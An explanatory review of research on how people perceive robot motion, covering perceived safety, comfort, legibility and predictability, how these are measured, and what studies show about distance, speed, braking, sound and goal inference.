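# Which properties of robot motion people care about and can judge

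## What does it mean to care about a robot's motion, and to judge it?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots behave around one another. Part of it concerns motion, including how close a robot passes, how fast it approaches, and whether people can tell what it will do next. Researchers have not yet settled on a vocabulary. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers on how safe people feel near moving robots and found the search difficult because researchers use so many different terms for the same idea.

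Suppose a wheeled robot brings a glass of water on a tray to a woman in an armchair, and the next day a man who was not there watches a recording. The woman is a participant in the encounter, and the man is a watcher, someone who judges the motion without taking part. He would also have been a watcher if he had stood in the corner of the room. An experimenter can ask both of them how comfortable the approach was, but they have very different grounds for their answers.

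The robot's trajectory is its path across the floor together with its timing. Two runs along the same curve, one lasting four seconds and one lasting ten, are different trajectories. A motion feature is any measurable quantity of a trajectory, such as the closest distance between the robot and the woman's knees. Other motion features are speed, acceleration (the rate at which velocity changes) and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). If a bus driver holds the brake down until the bus stops, the jerk is high and the passengers lurch. Easing off the brake just before the stop reduces the jerk. Low jerk is one common measure of smooth motion, and it helps a robot carry a full glass without spilling.

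### Perceived safety, comfort, legibility and predictability

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, as distinct from the actual risk of injury. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone working beside a fast robot with a sharp tool, who would feel constant stress even if the system could prevent every injury. People can also feel safer than they are, since a robot that looks soft may still hit hard if it moves fast enough (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*). *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) counts the psychological effects of an unpleasant encounter as a form of harm in their own right.

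Comfort is the absence of unease or strain while a robot moves nearby. Researchers often conflate it with perceived safety, and some treat the words as synonyms. Rubagotti and colleagues' survey covers discomfort only when it comes from a sense of possible harm. The two are worth distinguishing because the woman in the armchair may be quite sure that the robot will not hit her and still dislike having it hover behind her shoulder.

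Legibility is how early and how confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal from its motion. Predictability is how well the motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Suppose the woman's brother sits in a second armchair right beside hers. If the robot drives straight towards her, it also drives almost straight towards him. An observer who knows the water is for her sees the path they expected, but one who doesn't know has to wait until the last metre to find out. If the robot swings out early to her side, the observer who didn't know the goal understands sooner, but the one who did may wonder about the detour. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a reaching task with two adjacent targets. Ordinary motion planners look for short, efficient trajectories, and according to *Effects of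 Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), these tend to be predictable but not necessarily legible.

A robot can also make its goal obvious but violate expectations by jittering or abruptly replanning, as Pagliarani and colleagues note. A robot that rolls steadily into the woman's shins may be both legible and predictable.

### Caring, noticing and judging

Whether people care about a motion feature, whether they notice it and whether they can judge it are separate questions, and an experiment may answer one without answering the others.

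In the sense that experiments can test, people care about a feature if it changes how they feel or what they do. If the woman grips the armrest whenever the robot brakes late, she cares about late braking, even if she can't say what bothered her. Noticing a feature means being able to detect it. An experimenter could show the man two approaches that differ only in jerk and ask whether he can tell them apart. To judge a feature, people must also report on it consistently and correctly. The man might notice that two clips differ but call the jerkier one faster, or reverse his answer a week later. He might also notice that the robot passed to the left of the table and not care which side it took.

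What counts as a correct report depends on the property. A report of speed can be checked against the robot's log. For legibility, the experimenter knows where the robot was going and can check the observer's guess. Comfort has no such external record, because a correct report has to match the participant's state of mind. When a watcher rates comfort, it may also be unclear whose comfort they mean. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) told people watching their videos to answer as if they were the person on the screen. This makes the question clear, but it requires watchers to imagine what only the participant has felt.

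### Four kinds of measure

Rubagotti and colleagues sort the ways of measuring perceived safety into questionnaires, physiological signals, observed behaviour and devices that people operate during the encounter.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method, and many experimenters use nothing else. The best known are the Godspeed questionnaires, in which people rate a robot or their own feelings on five-point scales between opposite words. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists 24 pairs, which cover how humanlike, alive, likeable and intelligent the robot seems, and how safe the person feels. Only three pairs measure perceived safety: anxious or relaxed, agitated or calm, and quiescent or surprised. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS, has 18 items for warmth, competence and discomfort. The discomfort items include "scary", "dangerous", "awkward" and "strange", but discomfort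 itself has no explicit definition, according to HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024). A total discomfort score adds these items together, though an awkward waiter and a dangerous one are rather different problems. People also fill in most questionnaires after the event, so if the woman was startled for half a second when the robot braked, her overall rating may not show it, and certainly will not show when it happened.

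Physiological signals avoid some of this. Researchers record heart rate, breathing, gaze, the electrical conductance of the skin (which rises with sweating) and the activity of the corrugator, the muscle that pulls the brows into a frown. People cannot consciously control most of these signals, but the signals are hard to interpret. Heart rate and skin conductance rise with arousal, the strength of an emotion, whether or not the emotion is unpleasant. In experiments that Rubagotti and colleagues describe, Kulić and Croft hoped to use the corrugator to tell whether people felt good or bad about a moving robot arm. Its activity had been informative in studies where people looked at pictures, but it was irrelevant when the stimulus was a robot. Kulić and Croft later did better with models fitted to each person separately. They also found that attention matters a great deal, since a racing heart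 is little evidence about the robot if the person was thinking of something else. Muscle contraction also disturbs skin conductance, so the woman would spoil the signal by reaching for her glass. The survey found no study of mobile robots, up to 2020, that used physiological measurements.

Behaviour is what people visibly do, such as how much distance they keep and whether they step back or turn to look. Researchers can observe it without attaching sensors to people or asking them questions. But a person may step back out of politeness to let the robot through, and a person in an armchair cannot step back. People also differ in how visibly they react.

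A device that participants operate during an encounter can show when they feel discomfort. In *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions* (2004), Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn gave 28 adults a handheld slider with a happy face at one end and a sad face at the other. A computer recorded its position about ten times a second while a robot moved around a simulated living room. Most people forgot about the slider after the first task, and the researchers considered only seven people's data very reliable. One man moved the slider by accident while opening a pen, so the device recorded a feeling he may not have had. But two of the seven used the slider to report discomfort that they didn't visibly show when the robot passed behind them.

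The slider therefore provides a rare check on how well observers can see discomfort. In *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies* (Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2006), two researchers went through the videos of seven participants and marked every visible state of discomfort. The participants had reported 58 uncomfortable states on the slider. Both researchers spotted 31% of these, and at least one of them spotted 64%. In 72% of the 25 cases where both researchers saw discomfort, the participant had also reported it on the slider. So the researchers were usually right when they both saw discomfort, but they missed much of what participants reported. The sample is very small, but a casual watcher would probably not do better, since these researchers were looking for discomfort.

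Since each kind of measure misses something, Akalin and colleagues recommend combining several. They also note that people who feel unsafe show it in their faces, bodies and answers, while people who feel safe mostly show no such signs, so researchers can measure a lack of perceived safety better than its presence. A calm heartbeat and a still face are therefore weak evidence that the woman liked the approach.

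### Reliability, validity and equivalence

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Consistency can mean agreement between the items of a questionnaire, between two observers of the same video, or between the same person's answers on different days. None of these guarantees validity. For example, a questionnaire about a robot's motion that actually measured people's general opinion of robots would give very consistent scores, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the robot should have braked earlier.

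Researchers usually measure agreement between items with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together and can drop below zero when they move in opposite directions. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an alpha of −0.27 for the three Godspeed safety items. The value is negative because high numbers mean "relaxed" and "calm" on two of the items but "surprised" on the third, which researchers have to reverse before they add up the score. If they forget, participants who were surprised by the robot raise its safety score. According to the HRI Scale Database, the original Godspeed paper reports a measure of reliability, but the database's reviewers found no test of validity in it.

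Molan and colleagues followed the fuller procedure for their scale of perceived danger. They wrote 22 questions, which 340 people answered about one of four videos each. A factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers move together, found four groups: physical vulnerability, how menacing the robot seemed, how alert the person would be, and emotions such as nervousness. The researchers kept the three strongest questions from each group and confirmed the structure with 159 new people and four new videos. Alpha for the 12 remaining questions was 0.95, which is excellent reliability, though high agreement is unsurprising among near-synonyms such as "nervous", "anxious" and "stressed". The evidence for validity came from two further experiments, in which the scale predicted the data better than the Godspeed safety items did and scores changed with a real robot's speed. The in-person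 test matters most here because the researchers had built the scale from the answers of people watching videos. People who already disliked robots also reported more danger (correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 in the first two experiments), so part of any score reflects the person rather than the motion.

Statistics can also mislead when a study tests whether watchers can stand in for participants. Suppose that fifteen people rate the robot's approach from the armchair, fifteen others rate it from the recording, and the average ratings do not differ significantly. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result shows only that the data contain no strong evidence of a difference, which is not enough to conclude that the recording is an adequate substitute. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one.

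To support a claim of equivalence, researchers must first decide which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under half a point on a five-point comfort scale. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the armchair ratings are higher than the video ratings by half a point or more, and the other to rule out that they are lower by that much. The researchers can call the two conditions equivalent within that margin only if both tests succeed. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The choice of margin is a judgement about what matters in practice, and Tomek and colleagues ask researchers to state and defend it.

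Such tests need more people than most robot experiments have. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculated that an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is truly no difference requires 70 people in each group for a margin of half a standard deviation, 191 for 0.3 standard deviations, and 429 for 0.2. Designs in which the same people rate both versions need fewer.

*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) shows how far practice can be from these numbers. The study had 29 participants in two groups, one with a real robot and one with a simulation, and found no significant difference on any questionnaire item. The paper acknowledges that showing the absence of an effect would require an equivalence test. If the groups were about equal in size, then by the approximation Lakens uses, such a test could reliably have ruled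 out only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. One person in the laboratory group felt very uncomfortable with how the robot moved, but the study had too few participants to tell whether this was chance or a response to something the simulation leaves out.

### From answers to robot behaviour

A rating also differs from a choice. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (2020) treats a preference as the robot that a person would choose to interact with again, and examines how well questionnaire scores correspond to it. This matters in practice because some robots learn from choices. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. From many comparisons, a program estimates a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour and which the robot then tries to maximise. In its simplest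 form, the function multiplies each motion feature by a reward weight and adds up the results. Engineers use comparisons because nobody knows in advance how much jerk should count against speed when, for example, a robot carries a full glass towards someone. The resulting weights also govern how the robot moves around people who made no comparisons. If the people who compared recordings could not see jerk in them, their choices carry no direct information about it, and the robot may end up with a weight for jerk that has little to do with how the people near it feel.

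## Which features of its motion make people feel safe or uneasy near a robot?

Studies of how a robot's motion affects people's sense of safety usually put participants in the room with it, so most of the evidence on distance, speed and braking comes from people taking part in the encounter rather than watching it. Many of these participants were university students. The effects of these features are also hard to separate, since a robot that comes closer also looks bigger and sounds louder. Rubagotti and colleagues repeat a warning from the survey by Lasota and colleagues that speed, acceleration, distance and appearance interact, which makes it difficult to give a guideline for any one of them alone.

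### Distance

In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, much slower than a person walks. Each person pressed a mouse button to stop the robot at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four postures, from hanging down to stretching 45 cm forward. When its arms hung down, people stopped it at 62 cm on average in a narrow room and 66 cm in a wider one. When its arms were fully extended, they stopped it at about 98 cm in both rooms, and their comfort ratings fell from about 4.2 to about 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

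Part of this change is geometric, because the researchers measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. The extended hands reached 45 cm further forward, but people added only 31 to 36 cm of distance, so they let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the body come. The experiment can't tell whether people were watching the torso, the fingertips or the robot as a whole. This makes "closest distance" hard to use as a motion feature, since the number depends on which part of the robot the engineer measures from.

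Stopping distances also varied widely between participants, so a robot that halted at the average distance would be too close for many of them. To stay outside the stopping distance of 80% of participants, the robot would have to halt at 0.88 m with its arms down and 1.47 m with its arms extended.

Some unease also did not show up in when people pressed the stop button. In the narrow room, people rated themselves slightly less comfortable and their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal or mental effort, but they did not stop the robot detectably sooner. When Gao and colleagues asked afterwards what had influenced their decision to stop, 39 of the 41 people chose distance, 35 chose speed and 29 chose sound. The robot walked at the same speed in every trial, so speed cannot explain differences between trials, though people may well have used it to decide when to press.

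In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers each walked past a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. An operator steered the robot remotely, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Comfort rose sharply with the closest distance between person and robot at around half a metre, then levelled off at larger distances. A reward function that multiplies distance by a weight would not capture this, because it gives an extra half metre the same value whether the robot is very close to someone or already far away.

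The distances people prefer to keep from each other don't apply exactly to robots. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) asked 85 people to search a crowded picture for hidden figures. During the search, either a 1.4 m tall robot or a person working for the researchers came up beside them, aiming to get within 45 cm, a distance normally reserved for people they are close to. Two observers coded the videos for reactions such as anxious behaviour, changes of expression and stepping away. On a summed score from 3 to 15, people reacted less to the robot (9.7) than to the person (11.3). They may have been more forgiving of the robot because they didn't expect it to follow social norms. They may also have heard its motors as it approached, whereas the person wore soft shoes.

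### Speed

In the hallway experiment, the robot moved at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace, for half of the volunteers and at 2.8 m/s for the other half. Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the analysis counts 158 passes made by only 32 people. On the first pass, the slower-speed group averaged 4.25 and the higher-speed group 3.44, but on the fifth both averaged 3.81. Neither group's trend was statistically clear, but novelty may explain some of the effect of speed.

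People watching a robot also seem less comfortable when it moves faster. Jafari and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people watched recordings of delivery robots and reported less comfort as the speed increased.

The evidence is less clear at lower speeds. Joosse and colleagues also varied the robot's approach speed in their picture-search experiment, between 0.4 and 1.0 m/s. People rated the faster approaches as faster, but their visible reactions did not differ significantly. If anything, they reacted negatively slightly less often to the faster robot. People may have noticed the speed without caring about it, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 43 of the 85 participants met the robot, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 136 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

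Two experiments asked people what they thought of a robot's speed. Butler and Agah found that people preferred a robot to approach at 0.25 or 0.4 m/s rather than at 1.0 m/s. Dautenhahn and colleagues used a robot that slowed from 0.4 to 0.25 m/s as it came near. The final speed seemed about right to 60% of participants and too slow to the rest. So a robot can be slower than people want even when it is close to them.

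### Acceleration and braking

The best direct test, a second experiment by Joosse and colleagues, found no evidence that gentle braking puts people at ease. A robot drove up to 80 standing people, once each. It sped up and slowed down either gradually, at 0.1 m/s², or abruptly, at 1.35 m/s². The difference had no significant effect on any of the Godspeed scales, including perceived safety.

However, the robot's top speed was only 0.69 m/s, so the abrupt stop took about half a second and covered 18 cm. People also expected the robot to come to them. Hard braking from a faster approach could feel very different. The researchers also acknowledge that they would have needed at least 184 people for a high chance of detecting effects of the size they observed.

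An experiment with a robot arm found that slowing down can make a worse impression. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, tested an arm that moved objects in a workspace shared with a person. A controller predicted where the person's hand would go and steered the arm around it. In the four versions tested, the arm either slowed down or sped up while avoiding the person, and kept either a short or a long distance. The 111 participants, who had no special training, interacted with all four versions in person. After each one, they reported their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and rated the arm on ten four-point scales between opposite adjectives.

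People rated the arm as more hesitant when it slowed down than when it sped up (about 2.5 against 2.2), and also as weaker, more fragile and rougher. These effects are small, at about 0.3 standard deviations for hesitancy and 0.1 for roughness. Because ten scales were tested, the result for roughness (p = 0.037) could easily be chance, while those for hesitancy and weakness (p = 0.001 or below) are more secure. Average workload stayed between 2.4 and 2.6 in all four versions and did not change significantly. Distance had no significant main effect on workload or on any of the adjectives.

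People therefore don't always respond better to slower motion. An arm that slows gives a person more time to react, but it may also look undecided. The result doesn't show that slowing made anyone feel less safe, because none of the ten scales measured how safe people felt. The closest scale ran from aggressive to gentle, and Lopez and colleagues list no significant effect on it. They leave perceived safety to future work.

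### Direction and sound

There is little evidence on how a robot's direction of approach affects how safe people feel. Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spot*, had 21 people walk past Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, 32 times each. In half of the passes the robot came towards them along a corridor 1.2 m wide, and in the other half its path crossed theirs at an intersection. People rated the head-on meetings 3.2 out of 5 on average for perceived safety and the crossings 3.5. But the narrow corridor forced people close to the robot, and at the intersection they usually crossed before it did, so the difference may have little to do with direction. Dautenhahn and colleagues found a slight preference for approaches from the right and large differences between individuals. Woods and colleagues also compared approach directions, both live and on video.

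Joosse and colleagues' second experiment was a controlled test of sound. The robot played an artificial engine noise, which for some people grew louder and then faded, as a car's engine does when it pulls away and later slows down, and for others stayed constant. The changing noise did not significantly affect how safe people felt, but it made the robot seem more likeable, intelligent and lifelike, and people found the noise more helpful for anticipating what the robot would do (3.35 against 2.73 out of 5).

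Sound also affected how people judged speed. When the noise did not match the robot's acceleration and braking, people thought it approached slightly too fast (an average of 3.27, where 3 was the middle of the scale). The average was 3.00 when the noise matched, although the top speed was the same. People judging a silent recording can't use this cue.

### Sudden and inconsistent movement

Hashimoto and colleagues compared a "dominant" and a "submissive" style of movement for the robot Spot. In the dominant style it trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, and in the submissive style it crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. People felt safer with the submissive style (3.5 against 3.2). But they left the same amount of room in the corridor for both, and the robot's posture didn't detectably change who went first at the intersection.

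The participants' remarks are more informative about motion than the ratings are. One felt less comfortable near the robot after it "seemed to stumble" while turning around. Another found it more threatening when it raised or lowered its head "at the last moment". A third said its motion seemed unpredictable because it sometimes kept walking and sometimes stopped. Not everyone read the crouch as submissive, and one person thought it looked like an animal stalking its prey and about to pounce.

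All 21 participants rated Spot's safety after walking past the real robot. The 11 who had met it in person before the study rated it as less safe than the 10 who had known it only from photos and videos (3.3 against 3.5), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who have stood near the robot have seen it stumble, while promotional videos show it at its best. But a difference of 0.2 between such small groups is weak evidence, and people who had sought out the robot before may differ from the others in other ways.

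Gao and colleagues suggest that a humanoid with outstretched arms should stop at 1.47 m, lower its arms, and then continue to 1.10 m. They calculate that about 36% of people would want to stop it at 1.10 m with its arms out, compared with 8% with its arms down. In their experiment, however, the robot held one posture throughout each approach, so nobody saw the arms move at close range. The remark about last-moment changes is relevant here because that movement could itself be unsettling.

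Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, tried to separate unpredictability from other things that make people feel unsafe. Twenty-seven young adults, most of whom had never seen a real robot, sat and played a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 m tall with a rounded, friendly design. They played an ordinary round and then four rounds that each targeted one factor:

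- To reduce comfort, Pepper gave belittling feedback on every answer, even the correct ones.
- To make its behaviour unpredictable, Pepper announced an error and shut down for 30 seconds. It then drove to within about 0.6 m of the person with an alarming sound, opened and closed its hands twice, and went on with the quiz. Later it turned its head for no reason.
- To take away the person's sense of control, Pepper also came to about 0.6 m, showed arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds.
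- To damage trust, Pepper stopped responding for 30 seconds at a time and marked correct answers as wrong.

The average ratings after each round were as follows. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Round | Perceived safety (1–5) | Comfort (1–7) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quiz | 3.70 | 5.02 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Belittling feedback | 3.34 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
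| Unpredictable behaviour | 3.54 | 4.55 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Loss of control | 2.97 | 3.56 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Failures | 2.90 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

The differences between rounds account for about 12% of the variation in perceived safety. Only the loss of control and the failures made people feel significantly less safe than in the ordinary round. The unpredictable behaviour lowered trust but did not significantly affect perceived safety, comfort or control. Pepper came equally close in the unpredictable round and in the round that took away control, yet people felt much less safe in the second, so distance alone cannot explain the drop. The two rounds differed mainly in how much pressure the robot put on people.

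Akalin and colleagues suggest that the odd behaviour had little effect because it was brief and did not interfere with the quiz. Interference may also explain why Spot's inconsistency bothered people more. They were walking towards Spot and had to work out where it would go, whereas Pepper's players were seated and did not have to plan around its movements.

Ratings of safety correlated with ratings of comfort (0.78), control (0.72) and trust (0.67), partly because the safety questionnaire included questions about comfort, control and how reliable the robot seemed. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56), and men felt safer than women on average (3.67 against 3.06).

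### When felt safety and actual safety come apart

People felt less safe with Pepper when it misheard their answers, though it was no more likely to injure them. People can also feel no unease about a dangerous robot if they haven't noticed it. In the picture-search experiment, the researchers had to exclude five people who never noticed that someone or something had come right up to them. The arm that sped up while avoiding people seemed more confident and solid than the one that slowed down, though a faster arm would hit harder if it failed to avoid someone. Robots that learned only from people's impressions could therefore start moving in risky ways.

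Felt safety can also affect actual safety. A person surprised by a robot may jerk an arm or lurch into its path when it would otherwise have missed them. An engineer could make the robot keep far enough away to allow for the worst movement a person might make, but this would make working together slow. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, tried instead to make startled movements less likely.

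In one study, 29 people sat in front of a tablet, near a robot arm mounted on the same table, and took a quiz meant to keep their attention off the arm. Occasionally the arm moved towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the edge of the tablet. It moved at 0.25 m/s in some approaches and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in others. Two coders marked signs of startle or surprise in the videos, such as rapid blinks, twitches and freezing. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so trained watchers can judge at least this reaction from a recording.

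By far the most signs appeared on the first approach, when people did not yet know that the arm would come towards them. From the later approaches, the researchers worked out how often people startled at each combination of speed and distance. They then drew a line that was meant to keep the rate at or below 15%. The resulting speed limits fit a simple formula:

$$v_{\text{limit}} = 0.03 + 1.5\,d$$

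Here *d* is the distance in metres and the limit is in metres per second, so the arm may move at up to 0.33 m/s when it is 20 cm away but only about 0.1 m/s when it is 5 cm away. This limit is the Expectable Motion Unit. A second limit comes from data on collisions and injuries. The arm moves at the speed its task calls for unless that exceeds either limit, in which case it slows to the lower one. Beyond 30 cm, only the injury limit applies.

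Kirschner and colleagues tested the system on 11 people. At 15 cm or more, the coders saw signs of startle in at most 5% of approaches. The figure was 13% at 10 cm and 14% or 19% at 5 cm, depending on the coder. At the edge of the tablet, about 4 cm from people's fingertips, it was 25% according to one coder and 50% according to the other, even though the arm was moving at only 0.03 m/s. Slowing down did not make up for coming that close. The test had no comparison group without the speed limit, so it doesn't show how much the limit helped. The researchers also left the first approach out when they calculated the limit, so it is based on approaches that people already half expected. A visitor who has never seen the arm move would probably startle more often.

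A different way to connect the two kinds of safety is to put perception into the formula for physical safety. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, start from an index that depends on distance and speed:

$$S = \left(\frac{d - d_{\text{stop}} - 0.46}{3.7 - 0.46}\right)^{\rho}$$

In this formula, *d* is the distance between robot and person in metres, and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is the distance the robot needs to brake when it is approaching. The two constants mark the edge of a person's intimate space (0.46 m) and the start of public space (3.7 m). The model limits the index to between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). The exponent ρ varies from person to person. If a robot is 2 m away, approaches at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs 0.125 m to stop, so the fraction is about 0.44. The index is then 0.44 for someone with a ρ of 1, 0.19 for someone with a ρ of 2, and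 0.79 for someone with a ρ of 0.29.

To estimate ρ, the researchers staged a medical evacuation with 61 people and a wheeled robot. Thirty-one played casualties, whom the robot came to fetch and carried away, and 30 were bystanders along the route. The average ρ was 0.29 for the casualties and 0.97 for the bystanders, which Pandey and colleagues take to mean that the casualties tolerated closeness better. But the casualties reported feeling less safe than the bystanders (3.85 against 4.29 out of 5). From the first trial to the second, the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11, while their fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

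This is probably because the robot came right up to the casualties. The fraction in the formula was then small, so only a low ρ could bring the index up to even a moderate rating. If so, ρ partly reflects how close the robot came to each person and can't be read as a measure of temperament. A personal exponent may still be useful, but these results do not yet show that it measures what its name suggests.

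### How strong the evidence is for each feature

Jafari and colleagues compared several features within the same set of hallway passes, using a measure of association that runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. Comfort was most strongly related to the shortest time to collision (0.27), the number of seconds until robot and person would meet if neither changed course. Closest distance (0.22) and speed (0.21) came next. The gap to the side when passing (0.17) and the sharpness of the robot's turns (0.11) had no statistically clear relation to comfort. Time to collision combines distance and speed, so it makes sense that it had a slightly stronger relation to comfort than either, but the differences between the top three are too small to rank them reliably.

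None of these features predicts comfort well. The researchers combined six of them into a rule that sorted passes into comfortable and uncomfortable, and it was right 66% of the time on the data they had used to build it. People had rated 95 of the 145 passes as comfortable, so calling every pass comfortable would have been right just as often. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compares self-steering robots with remote-controlled ones and concludes that the remote-controlled runs had some quality related to comfort that time to collision, speed and closest distance do not capture.

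Across these experiments, the evidence is strongest for distance. It affected where people stopped a robot, how comfortable they were when it passed and how often they startled, though it made little difference to the adjectives they chose for a robot arm. Speed comes second. Faster robots made people less comfortable in most experiments, but some people found slow ones too slow. Surprise is third. An unexpected approach clearly makes people startle, but odd behaviour that doesn't affect what they are doing may not make them feel less safe. Sound is fourth, because it changed people's opinion of the robot and of its speed but not their sense of safety. Direction is fifth, because distance might explain its apparent effect.

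Acceleration and braking have the least evidence of affecting how safe people feel. The one experiment that varied them and measured perceived safety found no effect, and the experiment with the arm measured impressions of its character instead. These results give engineers almost no basis for deciding how heavily to weight jerk in a reward function.

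## Can people tell from its motion where a robot is going?

People startle when a robot approaches unexpectedly, so it matters whether they can tell from its motion what it will do next. An experimenter can test this by stopping the robot, or a recording of it, halfway and asking people to guess where it is going.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are different properties that often conflict, and defined each mathematically. Researchers had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictable motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explained the derivation and the experiments in more detail.

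### The formulas

Both definitions assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and even infants show surprise when someone's actions make no sense given their goal. A cost function *C* gives each trajectory ξ a number, which is lower for more efficient trajectories. The cost could be the length of the path, but in their experiments Dragan and Srinivasa used the squared speed summed over the whole movement, which favours smooth motion straight to the goal.

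An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest trajectory that reaches it. The predictability of any other trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises:

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}$$

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason in the opposite direction, from the motion to the goal. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has now reached *Q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal *G* is proportional to how likely it seemed beforehand, *P(G)*, multiplied by the probability that a robot heading for *G* would have started out this way. To find the second number, Dragan and Srinivasa consider every possible trajectory from *S* to *G*, weight each by e<sup>−C</sup>, and ask what share of the total begins with the piece the observer has seen. There are far too many trajectories to add up, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest trajectory. This gives

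$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

Here *V<sub>G</sub>(Q)* is the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching the goal by way of *Q* with the cost of going there directly from the start. A goal becomes unlikely if the robot's path so far is a detour on the way to it.

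Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal *G*\*, averaged over the duration *T* of the movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight *f(t)* is larger at the beginning because the goal becomes obvious towards the end of any trajectory. One example is *T − t*, the time remaining.

For example, suppose the robot with the glass of water starts at (0, 0), with distances in metres. The woman it is serving sits at (1, 4) and her brother at (−1, 4). The cost of a path is its length, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely to get the water.

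If the robot drives straight towards the woman, it passes through (0.5, 2) halfway. This point is on the direct route to her, but going to her brother through it is 0.44 m longer than going to him directly. The odds that the robot is going to the woman are therefore e<sup>0.44</sup>, or about 1.55 to 1. This is a probability of about 0.61, so the observer can still guess only a little better than chance.

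Now suppose the robot swings out through (1.5, 1.5). This adds 0.55 m to the trip if it is going to the woman and 1.53 m if it is going to her brother. The difference of 0.99 m raises the probability that it is going to her to about 0.73. But the extra 0.55 m on its path to her multiplies the path's predictability by e<sup>−0.55</sup>, reducing it to about 58% of the value for the straight path. If the robot moves at constant speed and *f(t)* is the time remaining, the legibility score for the entire trip rises from 0.58 to 0.65.

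The exact probabilities depend on how strongly the observer reacts to a metre of detour. Measuring the same paths in feet would change the probability from 0.61 to 0.81. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing trajectories than for predicting how sure people will be.

### What people guessed from videos

To test the definitions, the researchers showed videos to 432 people recruited online. In each video, one of three characters reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow their gaze. Each character had a direct trajectory, which scored higher on predictability, and one that swung out to the side, which scored higher on legibility.

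Some people, who knew the goal, drew the trajectory they expected, then watched both videos of one character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched it. Others watched a single video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew. Earlier correct guesses earned more points, and wrong guesses earned none.

The direct trajectories matched people's expectations better than the exaggerated ones, by 0.8 points on average. Guesses about where the robot was going scored 6.75 points for the exaggerated trajectories and 5.73 for the direct ones, while random guesses would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction the formulas predicted, but each explained only about 2% of the variation between answers.

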